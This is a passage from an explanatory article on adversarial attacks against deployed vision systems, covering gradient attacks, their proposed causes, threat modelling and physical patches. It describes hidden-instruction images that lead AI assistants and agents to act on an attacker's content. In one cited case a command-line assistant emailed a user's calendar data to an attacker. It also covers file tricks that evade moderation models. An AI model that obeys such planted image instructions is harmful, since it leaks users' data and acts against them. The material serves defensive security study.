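# Adversarial attacks on deployed vision systems and the security of images and other media

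## What adversarial attacks and multimedia information security are

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a trained model give an output the attacker wants. The input may be a photograph, a video frame, a file or the scene in front of a camera, and the changed version is called an adversarial example. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives a typical case in which an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a robin with 98% confidence. Shifting each pixel value by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255 makes the classifier mislabel the photograph, though it looks the same to a person.

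Multimedia information security is the protection of images, audio and video against disclosure, alteration, forgery and misuse, and the study of attacks on that protection. It overlaps with the study of adversarial attacks because neural networks now do much of the checking that this protection depends on. They match faces, filter uploads and check for signs of editing, so a change to the input that makes the network err can also defeat the safeguard.

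People fooled automatic filters before deep learning existed. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea back to spam filters, which senders evaded by adding characters to their emails. These attacks target a trained model in use and don't change it. Poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted examples in the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing, is a separate subject.

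### From pixels to scores

A common input size for a photograph classifier is 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. In the file, each number is a whole number from 0 to 255. The software usually divides it by 255, so the smallest possible change to a value is 1/255.

The network is a chain of functions, one per layer, each working on the output of the layer before:

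f(x) = f⁽ᵏ⁾( … f⁽²⁾( f⁽¹⁾(x) ) )

A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The last layer has one row of weights for each class. The score for a class is the dot product w · h, where w is that class's row and h is the list of outputs from the previous layer. A final step turns the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

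Training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce a loss J(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the network does on an image x whose correct label is y. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to each weight would raise the loss, and training moves the weights the other way. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient for the image, to find which way to nudge each of the 150,528 values to make the answer worse.

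The standard definition is short. An input x′ is an adversarial example for x if

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

while a person would still give both the same label. A targeted attack asks for more, namely f(x′) = t for a class t that the attacker has picked. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make. With the most common way of measuring distance, the maximum norm, it limits how far any single value may move. The definition is narrower than the danger. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a great deal and breaks any small ε, yet it may work perfectly well.

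The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They searched for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a network assign a chosen label to x + r, while keeping every pixel in its legal range. They made AlexNet, then a leading photograph classifier, label a series of ordinary pictures "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in pixel value.

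Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero.

They also found that an adversarial example made for one network often fooled another, though how often depended a good deal on the size of the change to the image. They trained two networks on separate halves of the digits. Examples made for one network caused errors on the other only 5.9% of the time at the original strength, and 43% of the time when they enlarged the change by more than half. Random noise of the larger size caused errors 2.7% of the time.

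### The fast gradient sign method and the linear case

Szegedy and colleagues needed a slow search for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with one step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The method uses only the gradient's sign, so each pixel value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

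The reason so small a step can do so much is easiest to see in a model with a single layer, where the score is w · x. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w · η. To raise it as far as the budget allows, set η = ε · sign(w), so that every term in the sum is positive. If there are n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by ε · m · n. Take n = 150,528, m = 0.001 and ε = 1/255:

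150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59

No value has moved by more than one step, and nobody could see the difference. In a two-class model that converts scores to probabilities in the usual way, a shift of 0.59 against the right answer lowers its probability from 60% to about 45%, which flips the label. With ε = 8/255, a common budget in laboratory tests, the shift is 4.7, enough to flip the label even when the right answer started at 99%. Random changes of one step per value mostly cancel, moving the score by about 0.0015 if all the weights are about the same size.

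If the average weight does not shrink in proportion to image size, an attacker can have a larger total effect on an image with more pixels, even though the limit on changes to each pixel stays the same.

Goodfellow and colleagues checked this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25, a change that is visible but leaves the digits easy to read. On the full set of ten digits, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

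Later attacks mostly repeat the step. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps along the sign of the gradient and, after each one, adjusts the image to keep the total change within the allowed limit. It is slower than a single-step attack but stronger.

### Why networks can be pushed this way

Researchers have argued about the cause of adversarial examples for more than a decade. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that they sit in tiny pockets scattered among normal images, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave almost like linear models, because that makes them easy to train, and so the sum above applies to them too. When they moved an image steadily along the gradient-sign direction, the scores changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong labels held over wide stretches, which would not happen if adversarial examples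 sat in tiny pockets. Near-linearity would also explain why attacks carry over from one network to another, since networks trained on the same task would all resemble the same linear model. When a deep network and a plain linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

The linear explanation of adversarial examples is only partly right. A network made of the usual layers divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its fast-gradient version lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear along the path between them than along a path in a random direction. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) had already argued that linearity was not a sufficient explanation.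 If networks were as linear as the explanation requires, an attack that takes one large step should also work about as well as one that takes many small steps, but it does not. The explanation is still right that many small changes to an image can add up to a large effect. This shows how a network could be fragile, but not what the attack exploits.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that adversarial examples arise because networks rely on features that are useful but not robust. A feature here is any number computed from an image. It is useful if it correlates with the correct label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst change within the budget. Features that are useful but not robust predict the label well on normal images but mean nothing to people, and a tiny change to the image can reverse their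 correlation with the label. Networks use them because ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy.

In their main experiment, they gave each training image a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network would classify it as another class, such as a dog as a cat. Then they relabelled each image with that class, so the whole training set looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

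CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, so guessing scores 10%. A new network trained on perturbed CIFAR-10 images with false labels scored 63.3% when the false labels were chosen at random. When every class had one fixed false label, so that anything a person could see in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer, it still scored 43.7%. Training on the normal data gives 95.3%. The new network can only have learned from the perturbations, so they must carry real information about the classes.

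This is the best single experiment in the debate, but it shows less than the title suggests. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other causes may exist, and they cite adversarial examples from which a network can learn nothing general. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of weights. An attacker has little reason to expect a blind spot in one network to turn up in another. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions whether the features are so alien, since some may respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers.

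Since 2025, much of the research has focused on what happens inside the network. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. ResNet-18, a common classifier, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers, and 1,000 directions cannot all be at right angles in a 512-dimensional space. Raising one feature therefore raises others a little. On normal images, few features are active at once, so these side effects stay small, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that the side effects add up on the target.

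Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out the best possible attack on a small artificial network from the angles between its features. Projected gradient descent found almost the same attacks (cosine similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 is identical). Attack transfer between such networks rose from 5% to 98% as their internal arrangements became alike. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

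Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. In toy networks, they found that changing either superposition or vulnerability changed the other. In ResNet-18, they could show only that networks hardened by adversarial training (training on adversarial examples so that the model resists them) appear to have less superposition, which they had to measure indirectly. Nobody has yet reduced superposition in a real classifier to see whether the attacks stop, so the stronger claim is still a conjecture. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this account to the earlier one: adversarial training makes the network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack in.

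In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) look at the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class, and ask how many dimensions that set fills. For a standard ResNet-50, it fills over 130,000 of the 150,528 available, while real photographs of a class vary along about 20. A set with that many dimensions passes close to every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. Across 18 networks, the sets had fewer dimensions in the networks that resisted attacks better. Salvatore and colleagues argue that this reduction is too general for the non-robust-feature account to explain, since that account would predict only that a hardened network ignores certain features.

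The high measured dimension may be partly a result of the fragility it is supposed to explain. The images were made by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network was confident. If a fragile network needs only a slight adjustment, the finished images will keep the spread of the original noise, and their dimension will be high for that reason.

Salvatore and colleagues write that the field has no consensus on the cause, which seems right, but someone can judge a deployed system without knowing the cause. On most of these accounts, the weakness comes from ordinary training on ordinary data, so a good test score is no evidence that a system lacks it. The ResNet-50 above labels 76.5% of normal test images correctly, and 0% once an attacker can alter them within a small limit.

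### What the attacker knows, and where the attack enters

In a white-box attack, the attacker fully knows the model, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient directly. Few outsiders have this knowledge of a deployed system. In a query attack, the attacker only needs to be able to send inputs to the model and learn from its outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on their own model, called the surrogate, and then uses that example against the real model. Much of the literature calls both query and transfer attacks "black-box".

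A physical attack places something in the scene, such as a printed pattern, that reaches the model through the system's own camera. It has to work across different distances, angles and lighting, and within the limits of the printer. Against a system that locates objects, a hiding attack makes the system miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it detect one that is not there. Against face recognition and other identity checks, a presentation attack shows the camera something false, such as a mask, while an injection attack replaces the camera's signal with a false one.

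This also applies to models other than classifiers. Vision-language models, which take images and text together and respond with text or actions, also turn pixels into numbers through layers of weights, so an attacker who has those weights can follow the gradient in the same way.

Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate means little unless readers know whether it applies to the model alone or to the whole system, including its camera, other sensors and any person who reviews the result. If there is a defence, the useful figure is the success rate of an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence.

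### Protecting the image itself

Goodfellow and colleagues described the linear case as a sort of "accidental steganography". Steganography means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking file. The comparison is apt because an adversarial perturbation is also a faint signal that a machine detects and a person does not. Multimedia information security has long dealt with faint signals in pictures.

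Multimedia information security protects four properties. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to see an image, such as a medical scan, can see it. Integrity means that nobody has altered the image since some known moment. Authenticity means that it really comes from its claimed source, and availability means that the people who need it can get it when they need it. Adversarial attacks mostly threaten a fifth property, the correctness of a machine's interpretation of the image, and they can do so while the file is intact and its source genuine. For example, an attacker can put an altered pattern on a road sign, where an untampered camera will record it accurately.

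The main tools are these:

- A watermark is a hidden signal placed in an image to mark its owner or origin. It should survive compression and resizing, and be hard to remove without spoiling the picture.
- A forensic detector is a program that judges from the pixels whether an image was edited or generated. It looks for traces such as noise that does not match from one part of the picture to another.
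- Detection of hidden messages, or steganalysis, looks for the slight statistical disturbance that a concealed message leaves in a file.
- A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image so that near-identical images get near-identical codes. Platforms use it to recognise known prohibited pictures after someone has cropped or recompressed them.
- Biometric systems compare a face, fingerprint or iris with a stored record to decide who someone is.
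- A provenance record is cryptographically signed data attached to a file that states where it came from and how it was edited. It does not depend on the pixels looking right, but it is no help when the file arrives without one.

In all of these except the provenance record, the conclusion depends on the image's content, so someone who can alter that content can try to change the conclusion.

### What makes a setting sensitive

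Attackers have no interest in most mistakes that vision systems make. A setting is sensitive when someone gains from an error and the error is seriously harmful or hard to reverse. An app that identifies mushrooms can make a fatal mistake, but hardly anyone would profit from causing one, so its makers should worry mainly about ordinary accuracy. A photo contest with an automatic judge gives entrants a motive to cheat, but the organisers can take the prize back.

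Guo and colleagues list driving, medical imaging, fraud detection, content moderation and factory inspection among the uses exposed to attack. In each, it is usually possible to identify who gains from a successful attack. A supplier gains when a defective part passes inspection, and an impostor gains when a face check accepts the wrong face. In content moderation, the uploader gains and can often try again after a refusal, while the platform cannot recall copies that other people have already saved.

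## Finding where a deployed system can be attacked and what damage would follow

Someone who wants to cause an error can target more than the neural network. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) describe a deployed product as a pipeline in which software prepares the input, a model scores it, and more software or a person acts on the score. Simple rules handle some inputs before they reach a model. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) evaluated the security of a machine-learning product in large-scale use and found, in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, that attackers had other methods besides adversarial examples. An assessment should therefore follow an image from the scene to the final decision and note what an outsider can affect at each step.

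### From the scene to the decision

Anyone who can stand in front of the camera or leave something there can alter the scene without access to a computer. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, mentions road signs and flashlights as ways to do this.

An attacker near the camera can cover or dazzle the lens. One with access to the device can also mount an injection attack, such as HitM, which Li and colleagues describe. It intercepts the camera's data before the operating system processes it. Remote identity checks are vulnerable to injection attacks because the person whose identity is in doubt owns the phone that takes the picture.

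If the system accepts uploads, the sender also chooses the file, including its format, dimensions and any extra layers. Software then decodes the file into a grid of pixel values and often shrinks the grid to a size the model accepts. The attacker can't change this software but can often predict what it will do, because many products use the same few libraries.

Outsiders normally reach the model only through its inputs. A decision rule then turns the model's scores into an action. If the rule blocks any upload that scores above 0.8 for nudity, the attacker only has to lower the score to 0.79. Rules can also make an attack harder. A car that brakes only after detecting an obstacle in several consecutive frames won't stop for a pattern that the model mistakes for an obstacle in only one frame.

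The last stage is human review, if the system has it. Many systems send reviewers only the cases the model is uncertain about, so an attacker can avoid review by making the model confidently wrong. An attacker can also overwhelm reviewers with false alarms, or make their screens show something different from what the model received.

An attack succeeds only if it still works after every step that follows its point of entry. Suppose a printed pattern fools a model in 90% of clean test images, a real camera captures it clearly a third of the time, and a reviewer catches half of the resulting errors. The attack success rate is then 90% on the model alone and 15% on the whole system. Attacks on road signs that worked well in the laboratory have mostly failed on commercial cars. An uploaded file skips the camera, so an attack sent this way keeps much more of its success rate.

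### What the attacker has to know

A white-box attack needs the model's weights, which some operators expose unintentionally. Sun and colleagues (2021), cited by Apruzzese and colleagues, found that 41% of mobile apps with machine-learning models did nothing to protect those models.

A query attack uses the system's answers to guide changes to an image. If the system returns a numerical score, the attacker can make a small change, keep it if the score moves the right way, and repeat. The search usually takes longer if the system returns only "accepted" or "refused". Companies that sell image recognition over the internet answer such queries as part of their business. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) used a vision-language model's responses to refine images with hidden instructions that take effect once the system shrinks the images. They report a success rate of 84.5%, compared with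 an average of 32.1% for fixed images made without feedback.

A transfer attack requires a surrogate that resembles the target, and such surrogates are easy to find because many products share parts. Many vision-language models and robots process images with open encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other software to use. An attacker can download one of these encoders and use it as the surrogate.

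Li and colleagues warn that a weakness in such an encoder carries over to every system built on it. Their examples include AnyAttack (2025), an attack on CLIP's image encoder that used LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images from the web. How well such attack images work on a product depends on what its makers changed, so an operator has to test for it. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems, and 48.1% said they took models from third parties and fine-tuned them, or trained them further on their own data.

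An adversarial example also stays useful until the operator changes the model or the software that processes its inputs. If a manufacturer leaves the same model in a device for years, an attacker can spend months building a surrogate and still have time to use it. A new version may not help much if it is only another fine-tuning of the same encoder. The assessment should record how old the model is, what it derives from and how quickly the operator could replace it.

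### One file, two pictures

Some attacks need hardly any of this knowledge, because one image file can produce one picture on a person's screen and another at the model's input. The model may label its input correctly, but that label is still wrong for the picture the person sees. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an early case, by Xiao and colleagues, as fooling the system but not the model. The perturbation budget doesn't matter, since the two pictures can be completely different. Adversarial training doesn't help either, because the model has made no mistake to correct.

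An attacker can exploit the step that resizes images. Shrinking a picture from 1,024 to 256 pixels a side leaves one pixel for every 16. The simplest method copies one of the 16, while smoother methods take a weighted average that gives some pixels much more weight than others. An attacker who changes only the copied or heavily weighted pixels can largely control the small picture, while a person looking at the large one mostly sees the unchanged pixels. Quiring and colleagues analysed this weakness and proposed a defence in 2020, when the usual aim of an attack was to change a classifier's label.

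In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), engineers at the security company Trail of Bits used the same weakness to hide written instructions from users of AI assistants. The text became legible only after the system shrank the picture. The attack worked against Google's Gemini through its command-line tool, web page and programming interface, and against Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI product Genspark. In the most serious case, a user gave the command-line tool a harmless-looking image, and the tool emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker. It could do this because the default settings for Zapier, a service that connects apps, let it act without asking the user. The engineers also had to work out which shrinking method each system used. They describe successful demonstrations but give no success rates.

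Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, do report success rates, most of them low. They tested 300 pictures with hidden instructions on four commercial vision-language models. An attempt counted as a success only if the model failed to report the text at 512 pixels a side but did report it after the picture was shrunk. The average success rate was 58.75% at 64 pixels, a size they chose as a stress test, but 17.68% at 128 and 5.60% at 336. Unlike Trail of Bits, they didn't fit the pictures to the target's resizing software, so the two results are compatible. A weakness that is hard to exploit without knowing the system can still be serious if an attacker has studied it.

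**Transparency.** PNG files and some other formats can store a fourth value for each pixel, called the alpha channel, which gives its opacity from 0 to 1. A screen blends each pixel with the background:

shown = opacity × stored + (1 − opacity) × background

If black is 0 and white is 1, a black pixel at half opacity on a white page appears mid-grey, since 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Software that discards the alpha channel, which stores opacity, passes the model a black pixel instead. Across a whole image, these differences can give the model a different picture from the one a person sees.

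*Transparency Attacks* (2024) demonstrated this on GPT-4's vision model. Xia and Chen (2025), in *AlphaDog*, tested 100 image-recognition systems, 80 open-source and 20 commercial, for the same weakness and found that 98 discarded the alpha channel. ChatGPT read a 20 mph sign as 75 mph, Amazon Rekognition identified a portrait of Joe Biden as Barack Obama with 99.9% confidence, and Google's Bard reported a dislocation in an X-ray of a healthy hand.

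One such image can fool every system that discards the channel, and making it takes no queries. But the method works only on grey images or the grey parts of colour ones, and the illusion can fail in a viewer with a different background, such as Preview on a Mac, which uses grey. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) extends the method to video and reports success against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Many phones now save photographs for high-dynamic-range (HDR) screens, which can show a wider range of brightness. To keep the file readable on other devices, the phone can store a standard picture together with a gain map, which sets how much an HDR screen brightens or darkens each pixel. Roughly, the screen multiplies each stored value by 2 to the power of its gain, so a gain of 1 doubles the value and a gain of −1 halves it. Both versions normally show the same scene, but a map with a separate gain for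 every pixel and colour can turn the standard picture into an unrelated one. Software that ignores the map will process only the standard picture, which may differ from what a person sees on an HDR screen.

Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels*, used this principle to build DRJanus, an attack that works in full colour and in ordinary JPEG files. They chose 100 sexual images that commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Tencent and Alibaba had all flagged when the content was in plain view. When they put the same content in gain maps over a harmless picture, all six services missed all 100, as did nine vision-language models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

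They also retested AlphaDog. Five of the six moderation services still missed every transparency image, even though Xia and Chen had alerted Google, Amazon and Microsoft to the problem. Eight of the nine vision-language models now caught them all, so most of the model makers seem to have fixed this older vulnerability.

An attacker can also do the reverse, showing the person a harmless picture and the machine an altered one. Shen and colleagues gave five AI agents tasks that depended on information in an image, such as sending a document to the address shown. The agents followed the attacker's version in 95% to 100% of cases. Zhao and colleagues found that web agents took harmful actions in about 4% of cases, compared with about 2% in the baseline runs. The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. For the attack to succeed, the web agents had to obey an instruction unrelated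 to their task, while in the gain-map tests the false information was what the user had asked the agent to look up.

DRJanus works only if the gain map stays in the file and the viewer's screen and program both support HDR. A platform that converts uploads to standard images removes the second picture, and viewers without HDR see only the harmless one. Shen and colleagues report that a major social media platform confirmed the weakness and rated it high severity.

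### What the errors cost, and to whom

Li and colleagues group risks by the part of the system under attack. When judging a deployed system, it is more useful to group them by who would be harmed and whether anyone could undo the harm.

| Damage | Example | Who is hurt | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object (hiding attack) | A car fails to detect a pedestrian | The pedestrian, the passengers | Not once someone is injured |
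| Invented object (appearing attack) | A car brakes hard for nothing | Passengers, drivers behind | Yes, unless it causes a crash |
| Wrong identity | An impostor opens an account; a camera system matches a bystander to a suspect | The person impersonated or accused, the firm | Partly: the bank can close the account, but nobody can give back days in custody |
| Flood of false alarms | A security camera raises hundreds of alerts a night | The staff, then the people they protect | The alerts yes, but not what slips past in the meantime |
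| Harmful action | An AI agent sends a private document to a stranger | The user, anyone the document names | Seldom, since the stranger has a copy |
| Loss of trust in the content | A hospital finds that someone has altered scans in its archive | Patients, doctors, courts | Slowly, and only if clean originals survive |

False alarms are easy to underrate because each one does little harm. But guards who have checked 200 empty car parks will start to ignore the alerts or switch them off, and then the attacker no longer needs to hide from the camera. The damage also depends on how often an attacker can repeat the attack. For example, a bank would treat one false account as a nuisance but 5,000 as a serious loss.

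### What real attackers do

Many practitioners doubt that attackers will use adversarial examples while simpler tricks work. Apruzzese and colleagues make the best case for this view, partly because they draw on company records. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that building a tool to produce varied attacks with no telltale pattern takes more resources than computing an adversarial example. They also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences, of which only 20% included experiments on real systems.

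Their first case is Facebook's defence against spam. A post has to pass four layers, which check for automation, then fake or stolen accounts, then abnormal behaviour, and finally prohibited content. Query attacks are hard because a blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and because the first layer looks for the rapid, repeated requests these attacks need. That layer does much less against an ordinary user who uploads a single prepared image. Apruzzese and colleagues expect most violations at the content layer to be small in scale and to come from real users. Layers like these are a good reason to lower the estimated likelihood of attacks that need many requests, but not of attacks that need only one upload.

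The second case comes from a company whose image classifiers detect phishing pages, which imitate a real site to steal passwords. In July 2022, its detector marked 9,174 screenshots as uncertain. The researchers went through 4,600 of them to find 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. The phishers had blurred the logo (23 pages), cropped it (20), restyled the company's name (25) or left the name out (16). Some had misspelled words, such as "Passwrd". Nothing suggested that anyone had computed a gradient, though the researchers admit they can't rule it out.

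This case shows that criminals do try to evade image classifiers and that simple methods sometimes work. It is much weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks don't happen, because the sample included only pages the detector had been unsure about. An adversarial example that made the detector confidently wrong would have been left out. Incident reports have a similar gap, since victims can only report attacks they notice. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures and got six results for "adversarial machine learning".

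In the third case, a 2021 contest, teams altered the code of ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams beat every detector on every page. The winners used only 320 queries, but that took two people the full 42 days. One person working alone used 608 queries and finished in 12 days. Researchers often measure the effort of an attack in queries, but that count leaves out most of the work. The contest involved web code rather than pictures, but it suggests that an operator should assume a skilled person with two weeks to spare can get past its detector.

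*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) raises the same objection outside computer vision, for systems that watch networks for intruders, which outsiders usually can't query at all. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes the fair counterargument that an attacker can run much the same search without gradients by trying random changes and keeping the best one. A gradient attack in a test therefore exposes weaknesses that cruder methods may also find, though more slowly.

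The objection largely doesn't apply to the two-picture attacks, because they are simple. They need no gradients from the target, and Trail of Bits has published a tool that makes images for the resizing attack. If real attackers prefer easy methods, these attacks are a greater concern than perturbations.

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed practitioners about how many systems give an attacker the access that research papers assume. Only 4.1% described a system that outsiders could attack with full knowledge of the model, while 34.6% described one open to attacks that need no access to the model itself. Outsiders could send no queries to 36.5% of the systems, fewer than 100 to another 15.5%, and an unlimited number to 15.6%. Eight of the 11 query attacks that the survey used for comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and about 24% of the systems allowed 1,000 or more.

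These percentages measure how many systems someone could attack in principle, not how often anyone tries. They cover AI systems of every kind, are based on what people reported about their own projects, and leave out access by customers and employees. They are mainly useful as a checklist. An operator can find out in a day how many queries a stranger can send and what the system returns, which matters more than any average.

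How likely an attack is on a particular system depends mostly on whether an easier one works. If blurring a logo gets it past the filter, attackers have no reason to build a surrogate model. Once the operator blocks blurred logos, the next easiest attack becomes the likely one, provided the gain is still worth the effort and expense. The same reasoning, with prices added, is used later to decide which protections are worth buying.

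### A worked example: uploaded identity documents

A bank that opens accounts online might ask applicants to upload a photograph of an identity card. A model bought from a supplier would read the name and check for signs of forgery, and a rule would then accept the application, refuse it or send it to a member of staff.

| Route | Attacker | Entry point | Knowledge needed | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
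| Stolen or edited card | A lone fraudster | The scene or the file | Almost none | An account in someone else's name |
| Two pictures in one file | A fraudster with a published tool | File format, decoding, resizing | How the bank handles uploads | The model clears one name while staff see another |
| Transfer attack | An organised group | Pixel values in the upload | A good guess at the encoder | Many false accounts until the model changes |
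| Query attack | An organised group | The application form, many times over | The bank's answers to repeated attempts | Many false accounts, and a trail of refusals in the logs |
| White-box attack | An insider, or someone who has copied the model | Pixel values in the upload | The weights | False accounts whenever the attacker wants them |

The main damage in every row is a wrong identity, which can only be partly reversed. The bank can close an account within minutes, but the person whose name is on it may spend months disputing the debts.

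The stolen or edited card is by far the most likely route because it takes the fewest resources. The query attack looks unlikely if the bank allows three attempts per applicant and answers only yes or no. It looks more likely if the supplier sells the same model to 50 other companies, since a group could spread its attempts across all of them. The transfer attack depends on what the supplier built its model on, which the bank can ask the supplier. For the white-box attack, the bank should ask who has copies of the model and whether any part of it runs on the applicant's phone.

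The first technical test should be whether a file can show the model one picture and a human reviewer another, because this takes little effort to check. Someone at the bank uploads a partly transparent PNG, a very large image and an HDR photograph with a gain map. They save the exact pixels that reach the model and compare them with what a colleague sees on the review screen, using an HDR display for the HDR photograph. If the two pictures differ in any way that matters, an attacker could exploit the difference without knowing anything about the model, and the bank should fix it before paying anyone to test for gradient-based attacks.

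## Testing attacks in front of the camera: roads and surveillance

Someone who uploads a file to a bank controls every pixel in it, but an attacker who sticks a pattern on a road sign or prints one on a shirt controls only the printed pattern. The printer can't reproduce every colour, sunlight and shadow alter the colours it does reproduce, and the lens and video compression blur the result. The distance and angle also change as the car drives up or the person walks past, and the attacker can't adjust the pattern in response.

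Distance alone removes most fine detail. A standard American stop sign is about 0.76 metres wide, and its width in the image is roughly

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width ÷ distance

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the sign is 15 pixels wide at 50 metres and 76 pixels wide at 10 metres. Turning it 60 degrees away from the camera halves those widths. A change of a few steps in each pixel's value would rarely survive this shrinking, so physical attacks use large, bold shapes. The area the pattern can cover limits the attacker.

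### Optimising a pattern over many views

Attackers prepare for changing views by simulating them. The standard method is Expectation over Transformation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018). Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, use a convenient notation for it. They write A(x, p, τ) for the image that results when someone places pattern p in scene x under conditions τ, such as a particular distance, angle and brightness. The attacker then looks for the pattern

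p* = arg minₚ E₍ₓ,τ₎ [ L( f( A(x, p, τ) ) ) ]

Here f is the model, L is a loss that is small when the attack works, and E is the average over randomly drawn scenes and conditions. For a hiding attack, L can be the detector's confidence that the object is there.

Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the attacker's software estimates it:

1. It draws a few dozen random combinations of scene, distance, angle and lighting, and pastes the pattern into each image accordingly.
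2. It runs the model on all of them and averages the losses.
3. It computes the gradient of this average with respect to the pattern's own pixels, and moves the pattern a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. It draws new combinations and repeats, often thousands of times.

A detail that helps at only one distance contributes little to the average, so the optimisation favours shapes that work across many views. Attackers usually add two penalties to the loss. The non-printability score penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and total variation penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera would blur.

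The method prepares the pattern only for conditions the attacker thought to simulate, and it improves average performance rather than the worst case. A pattern can score 90% by working at nine distances out of ten, but on a road, failing at the tenth can be enough to defeat a hiding attack.

### The stop-sign stickers and the person-hiding patch

The best-known physical attack is a stop sign with a few black and white rectangles stuck on it. Eykholt and colleagues trained a classifier to name road signs, then used such stickers to make it label the stop sign as a speed limit sign. Newspapers and technology sites reported in 2017 that stickers could confuse self-driving cars, a broader claim than the experiment supported. The classifier only had to name a sign, whereas a car's software must first find the sign in a full street scene, and it gets many chances to do so. In 2018 the group extended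 its method, called RP₂, to detectors, which search the whole scene.

The equivalent attack on surveillance cameras is a printed picture that keeps detection software from finding the person holding it. Thys and colleagues made one that worked against YOLO, a widely used family of fast object detectors. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* that flat patterns like this one tend to fail when the viewpoint changes or the surface bends. If the person turns sideways, for example, the camera can no longer see the picture.

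Both cases show that a pattern in ink on a surface can fool a neural network through a real camera, but in both the researchers knew the model they were attacking and chose the conditions. For years, hardly anyone tested how well such patterns work against a finished product.

### Three attacks on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) give the fullest answer for road signs in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They looked for published hiding attacks that had worked, in physical tests, on models other than the one used to design them, and found three: RP₂, SIB from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019), and FTE from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022).

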